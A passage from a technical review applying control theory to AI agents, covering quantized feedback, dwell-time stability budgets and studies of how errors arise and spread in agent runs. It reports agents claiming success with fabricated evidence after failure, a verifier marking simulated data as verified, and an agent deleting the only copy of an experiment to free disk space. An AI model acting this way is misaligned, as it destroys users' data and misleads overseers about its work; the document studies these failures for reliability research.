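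Although the two runs take completely different actions, the controller keeps x within D of its target, zero, throughout both. A system can therefore be sensitive to small errors and still succeed at its task, as with the programs that differed token by token but gave the same results.

In *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, Delchamps (1990) showed that no control strategy makes every run of an unstable linear system converge to zero if the controller receives only rounded (quantised) measurements. If the system isn't too unstable, some strategies can bring the state very close to zero and keep it there for a long time. Ordinary linear feedback, as in the example, behaves chaotically. A computer simulation can fail to show this chaos. With D equal to 1 and x stored as a standard 64-bit binary number, each doubling removes one binary digit, and the run that starts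 at 0.3 reaches exactly zero after about 55 steps.

The controller can achieve only practical stability, which means bringing the state from a large region into a small one and keeping it there. Fagnani and Zampieri, in *A symbolic approach to performance analysis of quantized feedback systems*, worked out how many cells and how much time this takes for a single variable. Suppose the starting region is 1,000 times as wide as the target region. The controller in the example reaches the target in one step but needs about 2,000 cells. A chaotic strategy needs only a few cells and lets the state wander until it lands in the target, which takes time proportional to the ratio of the two widths. If the cells widen away from the target, both the number of cells and the time grow only with the logarithm of that ratio.

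A loop can fail to settle even when the system is stable by itself. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Networked control systems*, studied a controller that keeps using an old measurement until the state has moved by more than 0.01. In one example, the next x is 0.9x − 0.3v, where v is the last measurement sent. With a fresh measurement at every step, x would shrink by 40% each time. With the 0.01 threshold, some starting points led to zero, some to a different resting point, and some to endless oscillation. The harm is limited because the old measurement adds an error of at most 0.003 per step, so x ends up within about 0.0075 of zero. An agent that replans only when its estimate has moved by a set amount since the last plan follows the same kind of rule.

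### How much information a controller needs

A controller's information can also be too coarse to keep the state bounded. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval of width W. In the doubling system, that interval is 2W wide one step later. A message with M possible values can narrow it to 2W/M. With two values (yes or no), the message only cancels the doubling, so new disturbances accumulate. With three values, the interval shrinks by a third at every step, and disturbances of up to B per step leave x within 3B of zero.

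In general, stabilizing a system requires a data rate, in bits per step, greater than the base-2 logarithm of the system's growth factor. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) traces this condition to earlier work. For the doubling system, it means more than one bit per step. When the controller receives one of a fixed number of messages at each step, that number must be at least one more than the whole part of the growth factor. A growth factor of 2 requires three messages, while any factor of at least 1 but less than 2 requires two. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that this minimum is enough even when disturbances have no upper limit, provided that very large ones are rare enough.

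Meeting the minimum doesn't make control accurate. With a growth factor of 1.9 and two messages, disturbances of up to B can still push x as far as 20B from zero.

If disturbances are unbounded, one will eventually push the state x far outside the range that a fixed set of cells covers. In the scheme of Kostina and colleagues, each message normally gives the sign of x, and the controller assumes that x is within a known bound. The sign doesn't show whether x has left that bound, so at set intervals the message instead indicates whether the bound still holds. If it doesn't, the controller stops acting and repeatedly multiplies the bound by a constant until x is inside it again, then resumes normal control.

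If an agent's task behaved like this system, the theorem would limit a supervisor that could only approve or reject each step. The supervisor would send at most one bit per decision, so it couldn't contain errors that more than doubled between decisions, however well it chose.

### Acting on old information

Delay can produce a cycle even when every decision is correct for the data available. Suppose the shop's refund agent has a lenient and a strict mode, and switches to strict when more than 6% of claims are fraudulent. In lenient mode, the fraud rate rises by half a percentage point a week as word spreads. In strict mode, it falls by one point a week. The shop needs four weeks to confirm which claims were fraudulent, so when the reported rate reaches 6%, the real rate is already 8%. When the reported rate falls back to 6%, the real rate is down to 2%. The real rate therefore swings between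 2% and 8% in an 18-week cycle and never settles at 6%.

Hysteresis slows this cycle but makes the swings larger. With thresholds at 5% and 7%, the real rate moves between 1% and 9% over 24 weeks. If the data were current, the rate would stay between 5% and 7%.

Coarse feedback sometimes helps stabilize a control loop that has a delay. Stepan, Milton and Insperger (2017), in *Quantization improves stabilization of dynamical systems with delayed feedback*, simulated a loop in which the controller reacts strongly to old readings. With exact feedback, each correction overshoots by more than the last, without limit. Rounding the feedback towards zero makes the controller ignore small deviations, and the state can then stay in a bounded oscillation whose size is proportional to the rounding step. A step of 0.05 kept the oscillation small, but a finer step could let the state escape those bounds.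 The benefit depends on a controller that overreacts and on low noise, so it isn't a general argument for coarse decisions.

### Switching between two stable modes

Two controllers can each work well alone and still fail when a system alternates between them. Suppose a system has two errors, x and y, and two modes:

- Mode A replaces x with twice y, then sets y to zero.
- Mode B replaces y with twice x, then sets x to zero.

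Either mode, used twice in a row, removes both errors from any starting point. But suppose a supervisor always picks the mode that clears the larger error. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, it picks mode A, which gives x = 2 and y = 0. It then picks mode B, which gives y = 4, then mode A, which gives x = 8. The error doubles at every step. An agent would follow the same pattern if it always repaired the worst-failing part of a program and each repair broke another part.

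In this example, staying in each mode for two steps is enough to prevent the divergence. For the general case, let V be a positive measure of the distance from the target, and suppose it shrinks at a rate of at least γ in every mode. Different modes usually need different measures, so a switch can raise V by a factor of up to ν. After a time T with N switches,

V(T) ≤ νᴺ × e^(−γT) × V(0).

The shrinking wins if the average time between switches is longer than ln ν ÷ γ. The time between switches is the dwell time.

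Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that a system switching among a finite set of stable linear modes converges if the average time between switches, called the average dwell time, is long enough. Some switches can come in quick bursts, because the result allows a fixed number of extra switches, called the chatter bound, on top of the average rate. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample showing that a dwell time that is safe as a minimum between all switches may be too short as an average. For linear systems with delays, Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, guarantee stability when the delays are below certain limits and the average dwell time is above another.

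The simplest way to enforce a dwell time is to forbid switching until a set time has passed. Hespanha and Morse point out that this can be dangerous in nonlinear systems, where a bad controller may let the state grow to infinity before the time is up. They use hysteresis instead. Their supervisor keeps a running error score for each of m candidate controllers and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times the best rival's. The guaranteed average dwell time is

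ln(1 + h) ÷ (2λm),

where λ sets how quickly old errors fade from the scores. With λ at 0.01 per second and two candidates, requiring a 10% advantage guarantees an average of 2.4 seconds between switches, and requiring 50% guarantees 10.1 seconds. With ten candidates, both figures are five times shorter. A supervisor with more options therefore needs a wider band to guarantee the same stability.

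### The stability budget

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this theory to AI agents that control physical systems such as vehicles. Their agent can adjust a controller's parameters, switch controllers, call tools, rearrange the workflow and revise its goals. Each of these uses up part of the system's natural tendency to return to its target. The system is stable if

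γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln ν₁ ÷ τ₁ + ln ν₂ ÷ τ₂.

On the left is the rate at which the system settles when nothing else changes. The terms on the right cover, in order:

- adapting the controller's parameters, at a speed of at most ρ;
- revising goals and other design choices, at a speed of at most η;
- the total delay τ from sensing, reasoning and tool calls;
- switching controllers, on average once every τ₁ seconds;
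- rearranging the workflow, on average once every τ₂ seconds.

The constants L₁, L₂ and β measure how sensitive the system is to each kind of change. Eslami and Yu call this inequality a stability budget because an agent that makes more of one kind of change has less room for the others.

In their simulated system, γ is 0.609 and ν is 2.2, so an agent that only switches needs an average dwell time of at least 1.30 seconds. If it also adapts its parameters, the minimum rises to 1.61 seconds at an adaptation rate of 0.15 and 3.77 seconds at a rate of 0.5. Above a rate of 0.76, adaptation alone exceeds what the system can tolerate, so no dwell time is long enough.

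Eslami and Yu then simulated two cases that combined adaptation, delay and switching. The first had an adaptation rate of 0.15, a delay of 0.03 seconds and a dwell time of 4 seconds. The second had a rate of 3.5, a delay of 0.20 seconds and a dwell time of 0.4 seconds.

| | First case | Second case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settling rate γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
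| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Remaining margin | +0.217 | −4.662 |
| Simulated result | Converged | Diverged |

The simulations agree with the budget but test it only weakly. In the second case, adaptation alone uses more than four times the whole budget, so the result can't show the effect of fast switching. (The state equation as printed doesn't contain the adapting parameter, so it is unclear how adaptation affected the simulation.) The two cases are also far apart, and a case with a margin near zero would have been more informative.

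Eslami and Yu call the sign of the margin a reliable leading indicator of instability, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem shows that a positive margin guarantees convergence if the constants are right. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many systems with negative margins are stable.

The paper's constants are doubtful. For simulations of switching without delay, it puts the boundary between stable and unstable dwell times at about 1.2 seconds in the text but about 1.35 in a caption. The higher figure would contradict the guarantee, which covers every dwell time above 1.30. Judging by the paper's matrices, the settling rate of 0.609 also leaves out a delayed feedback term in the simulated system. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the slower mode settles at a rate of only about 0.10. The theorem measures squared distance, which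 doubles the rate to about 0.20. The first case uses 0.392, so with the paper's other constants unchanged, the budget wouldn't certify that case, even though it converged.

### What a hysteresis band guarantees

Eslami and Yu also prove that hysteresis can enforce a dwell time. The agent calculates a score, switches to one mode when the score rises to h, and switches to the other when it falls to −h. Between two switches the score has to cross the whole band, a distance of at least 2h. If it never changes faster than M per second, the crossing takes at least

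2h ÷ M seconds.

The thermostat's band is 1 degree wide (2h) and the temperature never changes faster than 0.2 degrees a minute (M), so at least 2h ÷ M = 5 minutes pass between switches. The system is stable if 2h ÷ M is longer than the dwell time the budget requires.

The proof assumes that the score changes continuously and at a limited rate. Suppose the refund agent starts a fraud investigation when its estimate reaches 0.15 and returns to normal handling when the estimate falls to 0.05. If the estimate moved by at most 0.02 per step, each plan would last at least five steps. But a language model's estimate has no such limit, so one document can raise it from 0.03 to 0.40 and the next can bring it back to 0.03. Even reordering a description, as in Shi and colleagues' test, can move an estimate by more than the 0.10 gap between these thresholds.

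A band still prevents switches caused by fluctuations smaller than its width, but it can't guarantee a minimum number of steps between switches. An agent could enforce that minimum with a counter, but the counter would also keep the agent on a plan that new evidence had shown to be wrong, which is the danger Hespanha and Morse describe.

### Language models in the loop

The theory applies most directly when a language model supervises a conventional controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys such systems in power grids, vehicles and groups of robots. In the recommended design, the model adjusts targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with proven properties keeps the physical system stable. The state consists of measurable quantities such as position or voltage, so engineers can at least try to estimate the constants.

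Du and Chan match the model's weaknesses to familiar problems in networked control. Its response time acts as a delay. A failed call acts as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its old settings. Its output acts as a quantised signal because the model writes numbers as tokens and can produce only certain values.

The comparison with quantisation works for ordinary rounding but not for a wrong token. Rounding to the nearest multiple of D changes a value by at most D/2, and the bound in the doubling example depends on this. If a model writes 900 instead of 200, only one digit is wrong, but the error is 700. Du and Chan therefore treat wrong outputs separately, as disturbances that are probably below some limit, though very large ones may occur more often than under a normal distribution.

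Du and Chan then reason that a small error in a setting causes only a small error in the control signal, provided that the signal changes smoothly with the setting. If the fast controller tolerates small disturbances, the whole system stays near its target. They present this argument as a template for proofs, not a theorem. The argument fits a temperature target or a speed limit, but their list of possible settings also includes the choice of mode. An error in that choice can't be small, because the agent picks either the right controller or a different one. The effect of a wrong choice depends on how the two controllers differ.

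Control theory is harder to apply to an agent that works in text, because the agent's state consists of a conversation, some files and a partly completed task, and there is no agreed way to measure how far that state is from the goal. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the scaffold as the controller and call a run stable if its expected distance from the goal never increases. They leave the choice of distance to each task, and that choice can determine whether a run counts as stable. Suppose the refund agent opens an order history and finds something unexpected. It has moved closer to its goal if distance is the number of checks still to do, but further away if distance is its uncertainty about the right decision. The definition also counts a run as unstable if a coding agent has to break several tests temporarily to reorganise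 the code properly.

Zhang and colleagues propose another measure, control lag, which doesn't require measuring distance. It is the number of steps between when the scaffold detects a problem, such as a failed tool call, and when the correction reaches the model. An engineer can count these steps in a log. Control lag matters more when errors grow faster. In the doubling system, a lag of three steps would multiply an error by eight, but in a task where errors stay the same size, it would only waste three steps.

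To apply the stability budget to a text agent, someone would have to measure how quickly the agent recovers from an error when its plan stays fixed, and how much each change of plan sets it back. Eslami and Yu give no such values for a language model. Their simulations contain only equations, and they list methods for estimating the constants as future work.

Oscillation is easier to test than stability. Agents get caught in loops in some failed runs, as the next section describes, but returning to an earlier plan isn't always a fault. An agent that switches from plan A to plan B and back may have learned something that rules out B. A return to A without relevant new evidence is the pattern that matches control theory. An experimenter could count those reversals while varying the number of steps the agent must wait before it replans. A longer wait should reduce the reversals, but it would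 improve the success rate only if it prevented more failures than the delay caused.

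## How an early error spreads through one agent's run

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a text agent is from its goal, so they rely on simple probability models of how errors add up and on reading failed runs to find where things went wrong. For the same error rate per step, the models give very different results depending on what they assume happens after an error.

### Models of how errors accumulate

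The simplest model treats every step as an independent trial. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the run, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and the success rate rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. For an error rate ε, a repair rate r and n steps,

success rate = (1 − ε(1 − r))ⁿ.

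In this model, repairing 80% of errors is worth exactly as much as making one-fifth as many.

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, does not assume that errors are independent. The program has practised only in situations that the expert reached, so its first error may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. An early error can then spoil almost the whole run, and the bound on the average number of wrong steps is proportional to εn², where ε is the error rate and n is the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, a 100-step run has an average of 0.1 wrong steps if errors are independent, and about 4.9 if the first error spoils everything after it. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the second average to about 19. In both cases, about 90% of 100-step runs contain no error.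 The other 10% contain more wrong steps on average when the first error spoils the rest, which matters if each wrong step does further harm.

Errors cluster in recorded agent runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biology. In the software and computer-use runs, which had each step labeled right or wrong, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

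When errors cluster, an average error rate is misleading. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong after a correct step and 60% after a wrong one, so that about one step in nine is wrong overall. Then 34% of 20-step runs have no errors, compared with 9% if errors were independent at the same average rate. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate how many runs finish without an error and overestimate how quickly the others recover.

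However, the ratio doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose 90% of runs have an error rate of 1% and the other 10%, on very hard tasks, have a rate of 50%, with independent errors within each run. Pooling all the steps still gives a ratio of 11.8, because a wrong step is a sign that the task is hard.

### A proof of linear growth

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about agents that make a series of tool calls. They give each response a distortion score from 0 to 1, which combines missing or wrong facts with distance in meaning from the right answer, and add up the scores over n calls. The expected total grows at most linearly. With probability at least 1 − η, the actual total exceeds the expected one by less than

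(1 + C) × √(2n ln(1/η)), where C = α ÷ (1 − βB).

Here α measures how strongly one response can affect later ones, β is the factor by which that influence fades at each step, and B is the number of later queries that one response can directly influence. The result requires βB to be below 1.

The proof tracks the best forecast of the final total as each response arrives. These forecasts form a martingale, meaning that the next forecast equals the current one on average. If no single response can move the forecast by more than 1 + C, a standard inequality shows that the final total is unlikely to be far from its expected value.

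The linear growth needs no proof, because n scores of at most 1 can't add up to more than n, however badly the agent behaves. This also rules out exponential growth. The limit on deviations is a substantive result, but it is weak for short runs. With β = 0.7, B = 1 and α = 1 (the largest value the paper allows), the 95% limit on the excess is larger than n for any run of 112 calls or fewer.

The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tools that returned stored answers. Distortion rose by about 0.5 per call. After ten calls, the total for Qwen2-7B was 5.26. The calculated limit was 9.15, close to the possible maximum of 10, so the model had little chance of exceeding it. The test design also partly determined how quickly influence faded. The researchers made each new question depend on earlier answers with a probability of 0.7, then estimated a fading factor of 0.68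 to 0.71 from the results.

Actions that the agent can't undo don't fit the paper's assumptions. A response scores at most 1 whether it misquotes an order number or deletes a database, but the damage from the deletion has no upper limit. The analysis also assumes that a small change in the input changes the model's response distribution only slightly. Even when that is true, the agent acts on a single response from that distribution, so it can pay one claim and refuse another that is nearly identical.

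The third assumption, that influence fades, is the least realistic for such actions. A wrong sentence may matter less as a conversation moves on, but a deleted file is still missing 50 steps later. Fan and colleagues recommend checking against an authoritative source about every nine steps, by which time an error's influence has fallen below 5% (0.7⁹ is 0.04). The check can correct the agent's beliefs but can't restore the file. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then worked, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

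### Local error times sensitivity

The harm from an error depends on where in the run it happens. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, express this as a bound on the gap in success rate between a model and an ideal one:

gap ≤ sum over all steps of the average of (local error × sensitivity).

The local error at a step is the amount of probability that must move between actions to turn the model's choices into the ideal ones. The sensitivity is how much the chance of eventual success differs between the best and worst actions at that step, if the model finishes the run. Moving a probability of e between actions can change the chance of success by at most e times that difference, and adding up these maximum changes across steps gives the bound.

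Suppose the refund agent reads the shop's policy before the order history in half its runs, although the opposite order is slightly better. If it always reads both, the sensitivity might be 0.01, and the step contributes 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. A 2% error rate at the step that pays out money, with a sensitivity of 0.9, contributes 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018, which is more than three times as much.

The earlier models correspond to different assumptions about sensitivity. Sensitivity can be as high as 1 at every step if any error is fatal, and is at most 0.2 if the agent repairs 80% of its errors. In the quadratic model, which counts wrong steps, sensitivity can equal the number of steps left in the run.

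Li, Song and colleagues tested the idea on small models that searched for a path through a set of states. The models wrote down each state they reached and labeled it as new or already visited. Errors in handling these two cases made up 92% of first errors, and in most of them the model had applied the right rule but confused "new" with "visited". The researchers took 767 failed searches with this confusion and restarted each from just before the error. The models succeeded 16.5% of the time when they simply tried again and 44.5% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct label, a single binary choice. Correcting the whole entry added less than one percentage point.

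Repairing an error helps only if the model can finish the rest of the task. In a second experiment, the researchers repaired errors that two larger models tended to repeat. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test on which both models usually score over 89%, a single repair raised the success rate of failed attempts by 23 to 24 percentage points. On a sample from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general knowledge test on which they score 25% and 35%, it added less than 4 points.

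The paper's main figure is that 15.6% of the errors were reproducible, meaning that the model got the same small question wrong in at least two of four separate attempts. This estimates the local error, not the sensitivity, so it doesn't measure the paper's conclusion that only a small fraction of errors determine the outcome.

### When errors occur and when they show

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed timeline of failed runs. Its data come from seven models run with three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. After filtering, 1,794 runs on 89 tasks remained, and 1,184 of those runs failed. A language model drafted the labels for each failed run, and two people checked the full record and decided the final labels.

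The study marks three points in each failed run. The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, judged in hindsight from the whole run. Lock-in is the step after which no recovery was observed. The third point is the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message or a failed test.

| Point in the failed run | Median step |
| --- | --- |
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | About 12 |
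| First visible sign | About 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median time between a decisive error and lock-in was only one step. The median step for lock-in was five steps after the median step for the error, but the difference between two medians can be far from the median difference. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the error, while in 239 runs, about a fifth, the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

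One run with GPT-5 shows how an error can stay hidden. The task was to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder whose changes Git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked, but the agent was still in its starting folder. The search had probably found nothing. With an empty result, the command as written moves to the current folder, which is valid and so produces no error message.

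At step 6, the agent tried to create a branch in the repository and again saw no output, although Git normally prints an error outside a repository. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. At step 23, it tried to record the new files in Git, which reported that there was no repository. Zhao and colleagues put the decisive error at step 2 and lock-in at step 6, 17 steps before the failure became visible. Lock-in describes only what the agent did, because even at step 23 it could in principle have looked for the repository again and moved the finished pages into it.

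The error in this run was a false premise, an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer. False premises caused 30.7% of decisive errors, more than any other cause, followed by gaps in the agent's knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the error, or could have got it with a basic check.

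In another run, an agent had to create a shared folder and a user group. It combined the two commands so that the group command would run only if the folder command succeeded, and put "sudo", which requests administrator rights, in front of the group command. That command failed with an error because the computer had no program called sudo. The agent concluded that it wasn't allowed to create the folder, and built everything somewhere else. But the error was evidence that the folder existed, since the group command wouldn't have run otherwise.

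Errors like these are hard to detect during a run. A website in the wrong folder, for example, looks like normal progress to an observer who doesn't know where the site should be. Zhao and colleagues gave another model the first part of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in. When the model answered yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when given only the task's name. Adding the task's requirements raised this to 28.8%. The model flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

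### Recovery

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs overcame at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed recovery attempts.

Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases, but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal in time, compared with 37% of failed runs. This suggests that acting on a signal matters more than receiving one. However, a failed run had to respond before lock-in, at a median of step 12, while a successful run had until its end. The first visible sign in failed runs typically came at step 16, so some of the gap reflects how late the signals arrived.

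Few agents stopped once a run had locked in. Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by what the agent mostly did in its remaining steps.

| After lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
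| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to the failure rather than its cause.

The models in this study date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rahman and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The 71% in the 2025 data is a share of successful runs only, so the two figures are not directly comparable. About 433 of the 610 successful runs recovered from an error, while 1,184 runs failed. That makes the recovery rate among runs with an error about 27%, close to the later figure. Both studies drew heavily on public records of Terminal-Bench runs, so they may share some data.

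An agent's recovery depended strongly on the feedback it got. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment's feedback exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but got less useful feedback and tended to stay stuck. In 38.5% of runs with a mistake, the agent never detected it.

There is less data on the newest models. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on tasks that require searching for and inspecting physical objects, and all three failed most of the tasks. They performed the physical skills reliably when given the hidden information. They struggled mainly to find the evidence and act on it correctly, and the 2025 models had similar problems.

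The record of a failed run often contains evidence that could have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

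An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan, and the same problem returned in another form. No person checked the study's labels. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, so the study can't show how agents deal with errors they have already turned into payments or deletions.

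### Finding the decisive step

Several research groups have built test sets for diagnosing failed runs, with different rules for which step to label.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) and *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) take their definition from Who&When, an older test set.

| Study | Runs | Step that the label marks |
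| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 failed | The error that determined the failure, judged over the whole run |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | 95 failed | The earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2,518, failed and successful | The earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time |
| Barke and colleagues | 170 failed | The earliest failure without a later recovery |
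| Qi and colleagues | 486 failed | The earliest step whose correction would have brought success |
| Wang, Xie and Huo | 102 failed | The same |

These definitions can pick different steps in the same run. In one case from Who&When, the original label marks a web-browsing agent's failure. The system recovered by switching to another agent, so Barke and colleagues instead label the later step at which the run became hopeless, when an agent invented a file path.

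When the decisive error occurs also depends on the type of task. It came about a quarter of the way through the median terminal run, and Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the start of the failure 18% of the way through the run. But Qi and colleagues found that decisive errors often came in the middle or later part of customer-service and programming runs. They attribute this to the tasks, in which an agent gathers information before making its important decisions. The refund agent works this way, so its decisive error could easily be the payment itself.

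A failed run usually contains many errors that didn't decide its outcome. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and counted 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. Of the 331 errors that were not decisive, the agent later repaired 62%, 31% lasted until the end, and 7% remained but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used.

Automatic diagnosis tends to place the decisive error too late in the run. *TrajAudit*, a system that identifies the decisive step in a failed programming run, chose exactly the right step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. When it was wrong, it chose too late a step 81% of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. It found only 19% to 26% of errors in the first fifth of a run, but 54% to 57% of those near the middle. Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an early error leaves no visible change from good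 work to bad, because everything after it rests on the same mistake.

Accuracy figures for the same diagnostic system can differ widely between papers. Barke and colleagues report that AGENTRX found the right step in 36.4% of 44 runs from the longer part of Who&When. Qi and colleagues measured 25.9% on all 58 runs in that part. Barke and colleagues used new labels and Qi and colleagues used the original ones, so at least some of the gap may come from how the right step is defined. Across seven test sets in Qi and colleagues' paper, AGENTRX averaged 23.1%, and five of the seven models did better when simply asked to name the step. That paper's own system averaged 34.1%, only about three points more than the best of those models.

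### Hindsight

Most of these labels come from people or models who know the run failed and are looking for the reason. If nearly three-quarters of successful runs also contain errors, an annotator can almost always find something to blame. Wang, Xie and Huo tested their labels by correcting the marked step in 30 failed runs and letting the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded, which shows that correcting the step was enough. But the corrections could include a better diagnosis or plan, and the researchers didn't report how often the agent succeeded from the same point without a correction.

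Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the effect of an agent's steps instead of relying on judgement. They restarted the agent many times from different steps of its own failed runs and recorded how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before a step and 10% from just after it, the step lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points. They did this for 47 failed runs of a Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, averaging 331 restarts per run. Four language models also read the runs and named the first mistake.

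At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of 162 labels marked the step or short stretch with the largest drop. The oldest judge, OpenAI's o3, mostly placed its labels after that drop, as in *TrajAudit*. The newest, GPT-6.1 Sol, placed them before and after it about equally often, so the bias towards late steps may be weakening. GPT-6.1 Sol also flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in without saying so. A human annotator flagged at most one of those runs, but the agent's chance of success still didn't drop at half of the human's labels that the researchers tested.

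These measurements can miss a mistake that the agent makes in every run, because they compare each step with what the same agent usually does from that point. If the agent always makes the same false assumption, its chance of success is already low before that step, so the measurements show no drop there, even though an annotator would be right to call the assumption a mistake. The agent failed all eight attempts at 28 of the 150 tasks, and these tasks account for more than half of its failures. The method finds no decisive step in any of those failures.

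Chance also affects the 66%. The researchers tested most labelled steps with 16 restarts on each side. If a step lowered the true success rate from 50% to 40%, a test of that size would still show no drop about a third of the time.

### Decisive errors and close calls

A decisive error can occur even when the agent's estimate is far from a threshold. None of these studies recorded the margin at the decisive step, so the share of decisive errors that occurred near a threshold is unknown. The causes that Zhao and colleagues identified give only a rough idea of that share. An agent that lacks the necessary knowledge, or whose computer blocks it, would probably fail even if every estimate had a wide margin. The clearest candidates for a badly placed or narrowly missed threshold are acting before a basic check (3.7%) and continuing despite contrary evidence (4.1%).

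False premises, at 30.7%, could come from a small disturbance that tipped a close decision or from an estimate that was wrong by a large amount. The agent that built the website in the wrong folder treated an uncertain belief as a fact, just as the planning agents did when they entered likely connections in a file. But it may have been very confident that the command had worked, in which case its estimate was far off. The best available comparison is still the poker experiment, where about a third of the diagnosed wrong choices were close to a threshold.

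Restarting a run from the step before an error gives an indirect test of whether the error was a close call. If the agent repeats the error in nearly every restart, it wasn't, but if the agent repeats it in about half of them, a slight change could have sent the run either way. Shen and colleagues already have the restarts this test would need, though they counted successes and not repeated errors. Their results suggest that a single close call seldom explains a whole failure. About two-thirds of the judges' labels came from runs in which no single step accounted for half of the total loss, and the agent's chances of success fell over several steps.

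## How errors pass between models and agents

An error can persist after the run that produced it if another model or agent uses the result. The receiving agent usually gets only a conclusion, such as the refund agent's "refuse", without the probability behind it. In a pipeline or a team of agents, this can happen at every handover.

### Passing on one answer or several

Many language-processing systems of the 2000s worked in stages. One program found the names in a sentence, another worked out its grammar, and a third used both results to decide who did what to whom. Each stage passed on only its highest-scoring analysis, and later stages treated that analysis as certain.

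Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, passed samples between stages instead of a single best answer. The first stage drew one analysis at random according to its probabilities, the next stage drew one that built on it, and so on to the end of the pipeline. They repeated this many times and combined the final outputs. An analysis with a probability of 30% therefore shaped about 30% of the outputs instead of none. Sampling also avoids listing every possible analysis, which would be impractical for a long sentence. The method did modestly better than the one-answer pipeline on both tasks they tried, which were labelling who did what to whom and judging whether one text follows from another.

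The refund agent shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that one model works out which of a customer's two orders a claim is about, and a second model then estimates the probability of fraud. The first model gives order A a probability of 0.60 and order B 0.40. The fraud probability is 0.02 if the claim concerns A and 0.40 if it concerns B. If the first model passes on only "order A", the second estimates 0.02 and approves the claim. With both possibilities included, the estimate is

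0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.172,

which is above the threshold of 0.10, so the shop should refuse. Approving this claim has an expected cost of $15.48 and refusing it $8.28, so dropping the less likely order costs the shop $7.20.

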